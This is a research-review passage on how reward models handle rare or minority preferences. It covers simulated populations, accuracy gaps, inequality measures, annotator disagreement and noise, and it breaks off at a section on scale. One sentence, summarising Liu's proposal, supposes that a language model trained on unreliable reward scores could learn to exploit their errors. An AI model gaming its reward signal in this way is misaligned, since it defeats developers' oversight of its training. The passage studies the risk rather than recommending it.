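Common data rarely contradicts a rare fact, except when there is a popular misconception about it. Documents about famous poets contain little information about where an obscure poet was born, so a model trained without the relevant document mostly has to guess. In Feldman's two-label case, guessing gives 50% accuracy, but when majority and minority preferences conflict, training on the majority's can push accuracy for the minority towards zero.

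Memorising the minority's label doesn't help overall if the model can't see who the user is. Feldman's argument assumes one correct label per subpopulation, but here the same input has two. If the model switches from A to B on the pair above, it is right for 15% of people instead of 85%. Feldman similarly notes that memorising a mislabelled example can do harm if many similar examples contradict it.

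A user-conditioned model can treat each combination of user type and response type as a separate subpopulation, which restores the single correct label. But one example may no longer be enough. Suppose that 5% of users prefer casual answers, the rest prefer formal ones, and everyone picks the opposite of what they prefer 10% of the time. If a new user picks a casual answer once, the chance that they really prefer casual answers is

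(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

After one casual choice, the best prediction for the user's next choice is still formal. After a second, the probability rises to 81%. So the model needs repeated choices that it can attribute to the same person, or other information that identifies their type, because even a million extra pairs from other people wouldn't show what this user wants.

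| Lesson from long-tailed data | User-blind reward model | User-conditioned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising a rare example improves accuracy | Not on contested pairs, where it makes the model wrong for more people | Yes, if the choice reflects a consistent preference |
| Limits on memorisation hurt small groups most | Not on contested pairs | Probably |
| More data helps rare cases, if slowly | Not on contested pairs | Yes, if it includes enough choices from people with rare preferences |
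| Large models may rely on a shortcut that works for the majority | Popularity is all the model can learn on contested pairs | Plausible, with popularity as the shortcut |

On uncontested pairs, including those on unusual topics, the original lessons apply to both kinds of model.

### A proposal for reward models

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, applies the idea of a long tail directly to reward models. Liu hypothesises that reward models develop specialised circuits (groups of neurons that work together) for rare preference scenarios. These circuits receive little training, so their scores are unreliable, and a language model trained on those scores could learn to exploit the errors.

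The proposed method would compare the model's activations on common and rare inputs to find the circuits, then estimate how vulnerable each one is. Developers would strengthen the weakest circuits by adding training examples, penalizing unstable activations, and combining several reward models. Liu also states, without proof, a bound on the error for rare inputs that shrinks with the square root of the number of rare training examples. The work is a position paper with no experiments, so it provides no evidence that such circuits exist in reward models or that strengthening them would help.

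Even if the hypothesis is right, the method addresses rare inputs rather than rare preferences. It gives each extra training example a single target score, which assumes that one score is right for everyone. It also couldn't find a circuit for minority users in a user-blind model, because the activations for a given prompt and response are the same for every user.

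## How large is the gap when rarity is controlled?

In a simulation, researchers can set how many people hold each preference and know exactly what each person would choose. Zhao and colleagues trained several reward models on each of two simulated populations. A standard Bradley–Terry model was 31 percentage points less accurate for the minority group than for the majority in one population, and 47 points less accurate in the other. Conflict alone can account for the 47-point gap. The 31-point gap is harder to interpret because the minority in that population consists of people who make unpopular choices, and there may be many of them.

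### The two populations

In the DSP population, each user wants one of five styles. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) created the dataset for *Everyone Deserves A Reward* by having ChatGPT answer 13,000 prompts as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. They kept the original answer to each prompt as a fifth, plain style. Academic and business are the common styles in this population, and literary, entertainment and plain are the rare ones. Each preference pair compares a response in the user's style with a response in another style picked at random.

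The Personal-LLM population has 100 simulated users. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected eight responses from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each user's score for a response is a weighted sum of those ten scores. Zhao and colleagues paired each user's highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one, so few test pairs have close scores. The minority group is the 15 users (15%) with the lowest support rates.

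All the reward models start from Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters. Besides the Bradley–Terry model, they include Variational Preference Learning (VPL) and Group Preference Optimization (GPO), two user-conditioned models that predict a person's new choices from their past ones.

| | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | Gap (points) | DSP: minority | DSP: majority | Gap (points) |
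|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.2 | 31.47% | 78.76% | 47.3 |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 36.4 | 30.91% | 77.18% | 46.3 |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 54.8 | 33.73% | 78.22% | 44.5 |

VPL and GPO had information about the user but did no better for the minority on Personal-LLM than the model without it, and GPO did much worse. On DSP, all three models were within three points of each other for both groups. Another user-conditioned model in the same experiments, which learns a separate embedding for each user, did better, reaching about 70% accuracy for the minority in both populations.

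### Measuring inequality between users

Two group averages can conceal differences within each group, so Zhao and colleagues also calculate three measures from the accuracy for each user.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of these accuracies divided by their mean. For the Bradley–Terry model, it is 0.19 on Personal-LLM and 0.27 on DSP, which correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 20 points. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in accuracy between two randomly chosen users, divided by twice the mean. It is 0.10 on Personal-LLM and 0.14 on DSP, so two random users differ on average by about 17 and 20 points, respectively.

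Chance inflates both measures. Each Personal-LLM user has only 20 test pairs, so even if the true accuracy were 83% for everyone, the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 8 points and a coefficient of variation of 0.10.

The third measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against support rate. For the Bradley–Terry model, it is 0.77 on Personal-LLM and 0.68 on DSP. A slope of 0.77 means that accuracy is on average 7.7 points lower for a user whose support rate is 10 points lower. Having few test pairs makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it upward.

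A model that is equally accurate for everyone would have a slope of 0. A model that answers each question by copying another user, drawn at random, would have a slope of exactly 1 on Personal-LLM, because its chance of being right is by definition the support rate. The Bradley–Terry model's slope of 0.77 is closer to the second. Some link between support and accuracy is built into this population, since any model that learns what people generally choose will be more accurate for those who choose what others choose.

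The group accuracies are still needed alongside the slope. GPO's slope on Personal-LLM is 0.80, barely steeper than the Bradley–Terry model's, but its accuracy gap between the groups is 24 points wider.

### Why a rare style gets about 31%

A user-blind model that worked perfectly would score below 31%, so an accuracy this low need not mean that a model is malfunctioning. Zhao and colleagues don't give the following calculation, but it uses only their population shares and their method of making pairs.

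Take the pairs that set an academic response against a literary one. For every 60 labels from users who want the academic style, there are 5 from users who want the literary style, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the academic response a probability of 60/65, or 92%. The same rule holds for every combination of styles, and one set of scores satisfies it everywhere:

score of a style = ln(share of users who want it)

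The margin of academic over literary is then ln(60/5) = 2.48, and the three rare styles tie. Suppose a user wants literary answers and the four alternatives are equally likely. The model is wrong when the alternative is academic or business and right half the time when the alternative is entertainment or plain, so its expected accuracy is (0 + 0 + ½ + ½) / 4 = 25%. For a user who wants business answers, the model is wrong only when the alternative is academic, so its expected accuracy is 75%.

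| Preferred style | Share of users | Accuracy of a perfect style ranking | Accuracy of the trained Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 60% | 100% | 81% |
| Business | 25% | 75% | 73% |
| Literary, entertainment or plain | 5% each | 25% | 31% |

(Zhao and colleagues publish one combined accuracy for the two common styles, but that figure and the slope together determine the 81% and the 73%.)

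The trained model is closer to 50% than the perfect ranking is in every row, as expected if it sometimes fails to recognise a style. If it put a rare style above a common one 13% of the time, the minority would get 31.5%. Some responses are hard to classify. For example, when Cheng and colleagues asked for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", the researcher's sentence was about exploring new places with friends and the manager's was about spending time with family and close friends.

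Neither scarcity nor difficulty is needed to explain these numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each style, using a different language model and far more data. Accuracy was 92% for plain, 88% for entertainment, 85% for literary, 81% for academic and 78% for business. The three styles that Zhao and colleagues made rare are the easiest to learn, so a difference in difficulty would have favoured the minority.

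The calculation also helps interpret the results for VPL and GPO. Their minority accuracies on DSP, 31% and 34%, are about what a model with no information about the user would get, so they evidently made little use of the user information they were given. Even the user-conditioned model that reached 70% could fail badly on individual pairs. For a question about job hunting from a user who wanted literary answers, it scored a rhyming answer 3.77 below a sober one, which corresponds to a predicted 2% chance that this user would choose the rhyme.

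### Does it matter how rare a preference is?

For a user-blind model with enough data, a style's exact share hardly matters. If the five styles had shares of 30%, 28%, 14%, 14% and 14%, the ranking would be the same, and accuracy for the three least common styles would still be 25%. If every style had a 20% share, all five would tie and accuracy would be 50% for everyone. So on DSP, a user's expected accuracy depends on how many styles are more popular than theirs, not on how much more popular those styles are.

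The scores do change gradually. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the model's predicted probability moves further from the minority's true probability as the majority grows. Suppose the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority chooses it 10%. With a 60% majority, the model predicts 58% for A, which is 48 points too high for the minority. With a 95% majority, it predicts 86%, which is 76 points too high. The model ranks A first in both cases, so reward accuracy is the same.

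Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a similar result for the parameters of the reward model. The distance between the shared parameters and those that would suit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the model's internal features. With equal distinctiveness, the bound for a group with a 5% share is 2.4 times the bound for a group with 60%, but only 1.1 times the bound for a group with 15%. Once a group is clearly in the minority, making it rarer changes the bound very little.

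In practice, a model trained on little data may not reliably learn small differences in popularity, so a style with a 28% share might do better against one with 30% than the calculation predicts. Zhao and colleagues used only one set of shares, so their results can't show how accuracy changes as a preference becomes rarer. For a user-conditioned model, a smaller share also means fewer examples to learn that preference from.

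### Who is in the Personal-LLM minority?

The minority accuracies on Personal-LLM are fairly imprecise. They come from 15 users with 20 test pairs each, or 300 pairs, which gives the Bradley–Terry model's 56.67% a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.6 points. The 31-point gap is far larger than that margin. GPO's 34% is also clearly worse than the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy, but VPL's 50.33% isn't clearly worse.

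Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 300 pairs as independent. Zhao and colleagues drew each user's weights over the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. Zollo and colleagues recommend against setting α too low, because at 0.01 their users already clustered very tightly around the ten models. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.001 to make preferences more extreme. At that value, nearly every user is a copy of a single reward model, and each model has about ten copies among the 100 users, so the 15 minority users probably represent only two or three distinct preferences.

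This also means that about ten people hold each minority preference in Personal-LLM, the same as for any other preference, so these preferences aren't rare by head count. They are in the minority because the other reward models tend to disagree with them. DSP, by contrast, tests preferences that few people hold.

Some of the unpopular choices may be an artifact of the simulation. One of the ten models is a cost model, trained to give higher scores to more harmful responses. Zollo and colleagues describe a weighted sum and don't mention reversing this model's scores. If they didn't reverse them, the users that copy it prefer the most harmful response available and are probably among those with the least support. Low accuracy for these users would still be a prediction error, but few developers would want to fix it.

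Simulated users also differ from people in ways that push the gap in both directions:

- Each reward model reflects an average over many people, so reward models tend to agree with one another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which also used them as stand-ins for users, describes dropping every pair on which no more than two of them disagreed with the majority. Real people may well disagree more, which would widen the gap.
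- A simulated user never makes a careless choice. Dong and colleagues think that the consistency of real people is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on the scale that psychologists use for surveys. If people reversed one test choice in ten at random, every accuracy would move a fifth of the way towards 50%. The 31-point gap would shrink to 25 points and the 47-point gap to 38.

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with Americans who had answered the same survey questions. The match scored 0.839, where 1 is perfect, which was higher than for any language model in an earlier study. But Zollo and colleagues don't claim to depict human behaviour faithfully, and the result may not apply to the more extreme population of Zhao and colleagues.

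### A minority user with plenty of data

Dong and colleagues test more cleanly whether scarcity causes the accuracy gap. In their Personal-LLM population of eight reward models, User 8 had the least popular preferences, agreeing with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs, but had as much data as any other user.

| Reward model | Accuracy for User 8 | Average accuracy for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
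| Vanilla (one user-blind model) | 35% | 77% |
| Conditional (user identifier added to the prompt) | 36% | 79% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| Personalised (learned embedding for each user) | 57% | 88% |
| Individual (a separate model for each user) | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

The vanilla model was right for User 8 about as often as a majority vote would have been. Since User 8 had plenty of data, this is good evidence that conflict alone can produce a large gap.

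Comparing the personalised and individual models provides the separate-training test for interference. Both tailor their predictions to the user, but the personalised model shares most of its parameters among all eight users. It did 14 points worse than the individual model for user 8, but better for six of the other seven. Interference would produce this pattern, with conventional users benefiting from each other's data and an unconventional user losing out. However, this is only one user, and the two methods also differ in ways other than parameter sharing.

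VPL's accuracy matched the vanilla model's to two decimal places for all eight users, so it again behaved like a user-blind model. GPO's results are more puzzling, because it was the most accurate method for User 8 but scored only 46% for User 2, compared with the vanilla model's 82%. It was also the least accurate of the three models for the minority in Zhao and colleagues' Personal-LLM experiment. The amount of data might explain some of this, since Zhao and colleagues had 2,000 training pairs in total on Personal-LLM and Dong and colleagues trained on as many as 100,000. Either way, GPO's 34% in the first study doesn't show that the method inevitably fails people with unpopular preferences.

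A vanilla reward model, which ignores who the user is, loses much less accuracy when no user is far from the majority. On TL;DR, where all five annotators usually agreed with the majority vote, it averaged 64% accuracy with the largest training set, compared with 68% for the personalised model. On Personal-LLM, the figures were 74% and 88%.

### Conflict without rarity, and rarity without a gap

A user-blind model can predict people's preferences poorly even when no preference is rare. In P-SOUPS, the dataset built around opposing preferences, every user agreed with the majority vote on 51% to 59% of pairs, so there was hardly a majority to follow. With the largest training set, the vanilla model of Dong and colleagues averaged 49% accuracy and the personalised model 86%.

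*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes a simulation in which each user likes or dislikes each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and likes each one with probability p. At p = 0.5, all 8,192 combinations are equally likely, and every user has an exact opposite who makes the reverse choice on every pair. A reward model that doesn't take the user into account gives both of them the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy can't average more than 50%. In the experiments, a model of this kind improved as p rose and the users became more alike. But the results are averages over 500 new users, so they don't show how accurate the model was for users with unusual tastes.

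*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3% for three groups that shared one reward model. The paper calls the first group the majority and the other two minorities, but each group has 20 of the 60 simulated raters. The result is therefore evidence of conflict between the groups, but not of any effect of rarity.

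Accuracy can also be similar across groups of very different sizes. In the PRISM results for *P-GenRM*, the standard deviation of accuracy across large and small user clusters was only 4 points. However, the small clusters may have agreed with the large ones on most pairs, which would have made their members easier to predict.

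## Does the gap appear with real annotators?

Real annotators disagree often enough for a gap to arise, and reward models score the pairs annotators disagree on almost as decisively as other pairs. In rating tasks, algorithms are also less accurate for people whose answers differ from everyone else's. But no study published by December 2026 appears to have plotted a reward model's accuracy against support rate for real people, as Zhao and colleagues did for simulated ones. How much of the disagreement reflects rare preferences rather than noise is uncertain.

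### What a dataset needs

Several people have to label the same pair, because a single label doesn't show how common a choice is. Even four labels rarely reveal a rare preference clearly. If 5% of people prefer response B, there is a 17% chance that exactly one of four random annotators chooses it and only a 1% chance that two or more do. When the preference appears at all, it is usually as a lone dissenter, who might have clicked the wrong button. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excludes items with only three labels for this reason, and suggests that random mistakes by two annotators might be 100 times less likely than a mistake by one.

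The dataset also has to identify the annotators, so that researchers can check whether the same person keeps dissenting, and it needs many choices from each person. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the median PRISM user has 15 held-out pairs. If a model were 65% accurate for everyone, about 11% of users would still have a measured accuracy below 50% by chance with 15 test pairs each, compared with about 2% with 45 pairs each.

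Six public datasets meet these needs to different degrees. PRISM and Community Alignment both record choices among chatbot responses, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the two datasets. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair in MultiPref. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the 80 MultiPref annotators with enough labels to study individually. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored them and published the individual labels (*Diverging Preferences*, 2025). *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses the TL;DR summaries. DICES contains safety ratings of conversations rather than preferences, and its smaller part, described in *DICES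 Dataset* (2023), has by far the most people rating each item.

| Dataset | Size | People per item | Identifies annotators? | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1 | Yes | Median of 19 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | Yes | 350 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Yes | Average of 184; 80 people have at least 60 |
| HelpSteer2, with individual labels | About 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | Unclear | Unclear |
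| Reddit TL;DR | 64,832 judgements | 1 for some pairs, 22 for others | Yes | Enough to study the busiest annotators |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes | Median of 67 |

PRISM has only one person per prompt, so researchers can't calculate support rates from it directly. MultiPref and the shared prompts in Community Alignment come closest to meeting all the requirements.

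Even a dataset with all these features can miss a rare preference if the responses are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but annotators can't express a preference for the religious one if every candidate reply is secular. When the researchers took four responses to the same prompt from a single language model, on average 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%, and Community Alignment uses that method.

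If the responses being compared vary little, a religious user's choices might look much like everyone else's. A reward model could then predict those choices well without learning that the user prefers religious replies. Accuracy gaps measured on such data may therefore understate the true gap.

### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

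Three of the researchers then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
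| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long. People could reasonably differ on which is better, and the study attributes most disagreements to individual tastes rather than annotation errors.

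That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers identified the causes by interpreting each pair, and they agreed with one another only moderately. They also didn't check whether the annotator who preferred the short answer about necklaces chose short answers elsewhere. The study shows that people have sensible reasons to disagree about many pairs, but a rare preference also has to be consistent across pairs.

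Research on summaries supports a different explanation, that people disagree when the two options are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor attribute much of the difference in agreement between pairs of summaries to how far apart the two summaries are in quality. Two summaries of a Reddit post received 11 votes each, while in another pair one summary received all 22 votes.

They also report that the researchers who built the TL;DR dataset agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95%. Someone with a firm preference for short summaries might give in to colleagues, but agreement that high suggests that many of the original disagreements were close calls or oversights. Summaries have a clearer purpose than the chatbot answers in MultiPref, so the same may not be true of disagreements there.

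### How reward models score contested pairs

In theory, a user-blind model trained on every label should give small margins to pairs that annotators disagree on. The best margin is 1.1 when annotators split three to one and zero when they split evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry models from Llama-3-8B, some on majority votes and some on every individual label, and examining their scores on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

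Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair without it. If a model's margins carried no information about disagreement, its AUROC would be 50%.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority votes | 46% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every label | 44% | 49% |
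| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 49% | – |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 40% | – |

All the figures are below 50%, so the margins on contested pairs were, if anything, slightly larger than on the other pairs. Training on every label instead of a majority vote made little difference.

The models did react to some kinds of uncertainty. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels to predict scores from 1 to 5, gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner. The difference was 0.86 points when most annotators called the pair a tie, but 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. The model therefore scored divisive pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

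One possible explanation is that divisive pairs often differ in an obvious way, such as length. The theoretical margin assumes that the model can fit each pair separately, but on a new pair the model has to generalise from features like length. Suppose most people like longer answers and a minority dislikes them. A model that has learned the majority's taste gives its largest margins when one answer is far longer, which is also when the minority is most likely to object. A large margin then doesn't mean that nearly everyone agrees, so looking for small margins is a poor way to find contested pairs.

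Language models acting as judges have a similar problem. With a standard judging prompt on MultiPref, they picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 43% of pairs where annotators agreed on a tie.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model's predictions with annotators' estimates of how opinion would divide. Three annotators were given 25 answer pairs from each of six datasets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. They also sorted the prompts into those with one correct answer and those with several.

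The correlation between the model's predictions and the estimated divisions was 0.80 for the 44 pairs with one correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 pairs with several. The average error was 16 percentage points for the first group and 26 for the second. On pairs from two datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the correlations fell to 0.69 and 0.25, although only ten of those pairs had a single correct answer.

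The model therefore predicted opinion less well on subjective questions, where rare preferences are most likely to matter. But the comparison relies on three annotators' guesses about what ten other people would choose. Those guesses could underestimate how many people hold a rare preference, especially if none of the three annotators shared it.

Removing contested pairs from the training data isn't an obvious solution. Gooding and Mansoor trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 TL;DR comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one random sample. On 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, the model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate.

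The balanced set also produced the scores that best matched experts' ratings of summary relevance. The rank correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement set and 0.09 for the low-agreement set. Gooding and Mansoor think reward models learn only superficial differences from the easiest comparisons. The experiment measures average accuracy, though, so it doesn't show whether people with unusual preferences benefited.

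### Are people who disagree with others harder to predict?

The closest evidence comes from rating tasks. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) collected 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, sentiment or hatefulness. They trained 15 algorithms on each dataset to fill in each person's missing ratings. Most of the algorithms are user-conditioned, meaning they learn from each person's earlier answers.

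For each person, the researchers calculated the share of other annotators who rated the same text differently, then averaged this share over texts. One minus this average is the average-agreement version of the support rate. The researchers also counted how many of the texts each person had rated, and estimated how both measures relate to the prediction error.

People who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. If both the ratings and the predictions are yes or no, this means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 ratings (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3). The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms, so the problem isn't specific to one design.

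The effect is small compared with the simulated gaps of 31 and 47 points, although the measures differ too much for an exact comparison. Real annotators in these datasets may also disagree less sharply than simulated users do.

The number of ratings a person had given made no clear difference. Rating fewer texts was associated with only 0.1 more mistakes per 100, and the confidence interval included zero. This is evidence against the gap being caused mainly by having too few labels from each person. Having too little data from like-minded people may still contribute, because someone can provide hundreds of ratings and still be the only annotator with a particular view.

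However, the study is correlational, and its annotators rated texts rather than comparing two responses. Careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict, so the result doesn't establish that the algorithms are less accurate for people with consistent minority opinions.

Results for reward models on real people are usually averages. In *PEBS* (2026), for example, a seven-billion-parameter model predicted the choices of 278 new PRISM users with 64.0% accuracy. That average doesn't show how much less accurate the model was, if at all, for users with rare preferences.

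*P-GenRM* is similarly accurate for large and small clusters of PRISM users, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the clusters are based on written descriptions of what each person seems to want rather than on how often their choices match other people's.

### Demographic groups

A demographic minority can be among the groups whose opinions a reward model matches best. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from American public opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into percentages, compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and ranked the groups by how closely they matched.

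The rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was higher for groups defined by income (0.91) or political party (0.83), much lower for ethnicity (0.30), and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05). Overall, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

People who gave their political party as "Other" also ranked well, although they are presumably far fewer than Democrats or Republicans. Evidently, reward models can match a small group's opinions well. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked worse.

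However, a model can match one group's distribution of answers more closely than another's and still have lower reward accuracy for that group. Suppose a model's scores on a yes-or-no question translate into 55% for yes and 45% for no. The model differs by 5 points from a group that is evenly divided and by 35 points from a group in which 90% say yes. But it ranks yes first, which is right for half of the first group and 90% of the second.

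This could explain part of the ranking. If a model's scores are close together, groups with strong shared views would tend to match it badly, even when the model ranks their preferred answers first. All seven models predate 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Yang also cites Mire and colleagues (2025), who found dialect biases in reward models. This is a separate problem from rare preferences, because a model may score a response badly for being written in an unfamiliar dialect even if speakers of that dialect want the same information and tone as everyone else.

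### Could apparent rare preferences be noise?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If they are right, a dissenting label may be weak evidence of what the annotator will want next time.

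The evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In one exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One annotator saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 cases in which the same person scored nearly identical material twice, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points.

They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Inconsistency therefore doesn't average out like random error, and a group of inconsistent annotators could look like a minority with unusually permissive views.

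But filtering might also remove people with a real minority opinion. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Noise could even produce the pattern that a study of rare preferences would look for. Imagine a set of pairs on which 90% of people choose the same response, and a user-blind model that always predicts that response:

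| How the person chooses | Support rate | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the popular response | 90% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the unpopular response | 10% | 0% |

Accuracy rises with support even if everyone in the data is either conventional or careless. But random choices can't lower a model's expected accuracy on a person below 50%. If a user-blind model predicts only 20% of someone's choices correctly over many pairs, that person almost certainly has a consistent preference that differs from the majority's.

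Other evidence suggests that disagreement isn't all noise. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted how offensive individual people would find a text, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). This is a rating task rather than reward modelling, but it tests whether facts about a person help to predict their judgements:

| Information given to the model | Average error (points) |
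|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and annotator identifier | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers about online experiences | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics and survey answers together reduced the error by 22%. Pure noise would be unrelated to an annotator's background, so some of the disagreement must be systematic. The identifier didn't help, perhaps because each annotator had rated only 20 texts and language models use descriptions better than arbitrary codes.

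Some of the improvement might come from predicting how harshly people rate. An annotator who rates every text one point higher than others do differs from them predictably, but would rank any two texts in the same order. That difference would disappear in a comparison task.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined pairs of annotators who had given different labels to the same post in a hate speech dataset and had marked the words that influenced them. In 73% of these pairs, the marked words overlapped substantially, so the two annotators seem to have noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people disagreed considerably about how similar two responses were, but when they rated the same responses again after a delay, no rating changed by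 more than one point on a five-point scale.

### What repeated questions can show

Asking the same person the same question twice is the most direct way to separate a stable preference from noise. Suppose 15 of 100 people choose B over A, and all 100 answer again a week later.

| Explanation for the 15 choices | How many of the 15 choose B again? |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 15% chance of choosing B | About 2 |
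| The 15 people all consistently prefer B | 15 |
| Ten people prefer B, and five others made a mistake | About 10 |

In all three cases, about 15 people in total choose B the second time, so collecting more anonymous labels wouldn't help tell the cases apart. Researchers have to know who gave each answer and wait long enough for people to forget their first choice. Changing the order of the responses also helps.

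Annotators can disagree consistently without having different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every time, yet clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

Few preference datasets include repeated questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared the same chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

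No reward model can predict a person's choices perfectly if that person doesn't repeat them. If someone has a probability p of choosing their usual favourite each time, and the two occasions are independent, then

chance of the same choice twice = p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat rate of 68% gives p = 80%, so a model that always predicted the person's usual favourite would be right 80% of the time. But the repeat rate would also be 68% if the person were certain about 36% of pairs and guessed on the other 64%, and then the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. The ceiling therefore lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs.

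The repeat rate comes from only 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points. People could also answer "about the same", and changing to that answer counted as inconsistent, so the ceiling may be higher for forced choices.

For pairs on which people had a clear preference, the same calculation gives an accuracy ceiling between 74% and 85%. The study's reward model reached 72.8% on such pairs, so it may have been close to the best possible result, although a comparison with 100% would suggest much more room for improvement.

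Annotators' inconsistency can shrink a real accuracy gap between groups, but it can also create a gap when the model has no bias. Suppose conventional users choose their usual favourite 90% of the time and unconventional users choose theirs 70% of the time. A model that always predicted each user's usual favourite would be 20 points less accurate for the unconventional users.

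## Do larger models or more data close the gap?

Larger models and more data should help a user-conditioned reward model learn rare preferences from few examples, but they can't resolve disagreements between users in a model that has no information about the user. Most of the evidence fits this expectation, but nearly all of it is indirect, since few researchers have measured the effect of scale on common and rare preferences separately.

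### Scale and matters of taste

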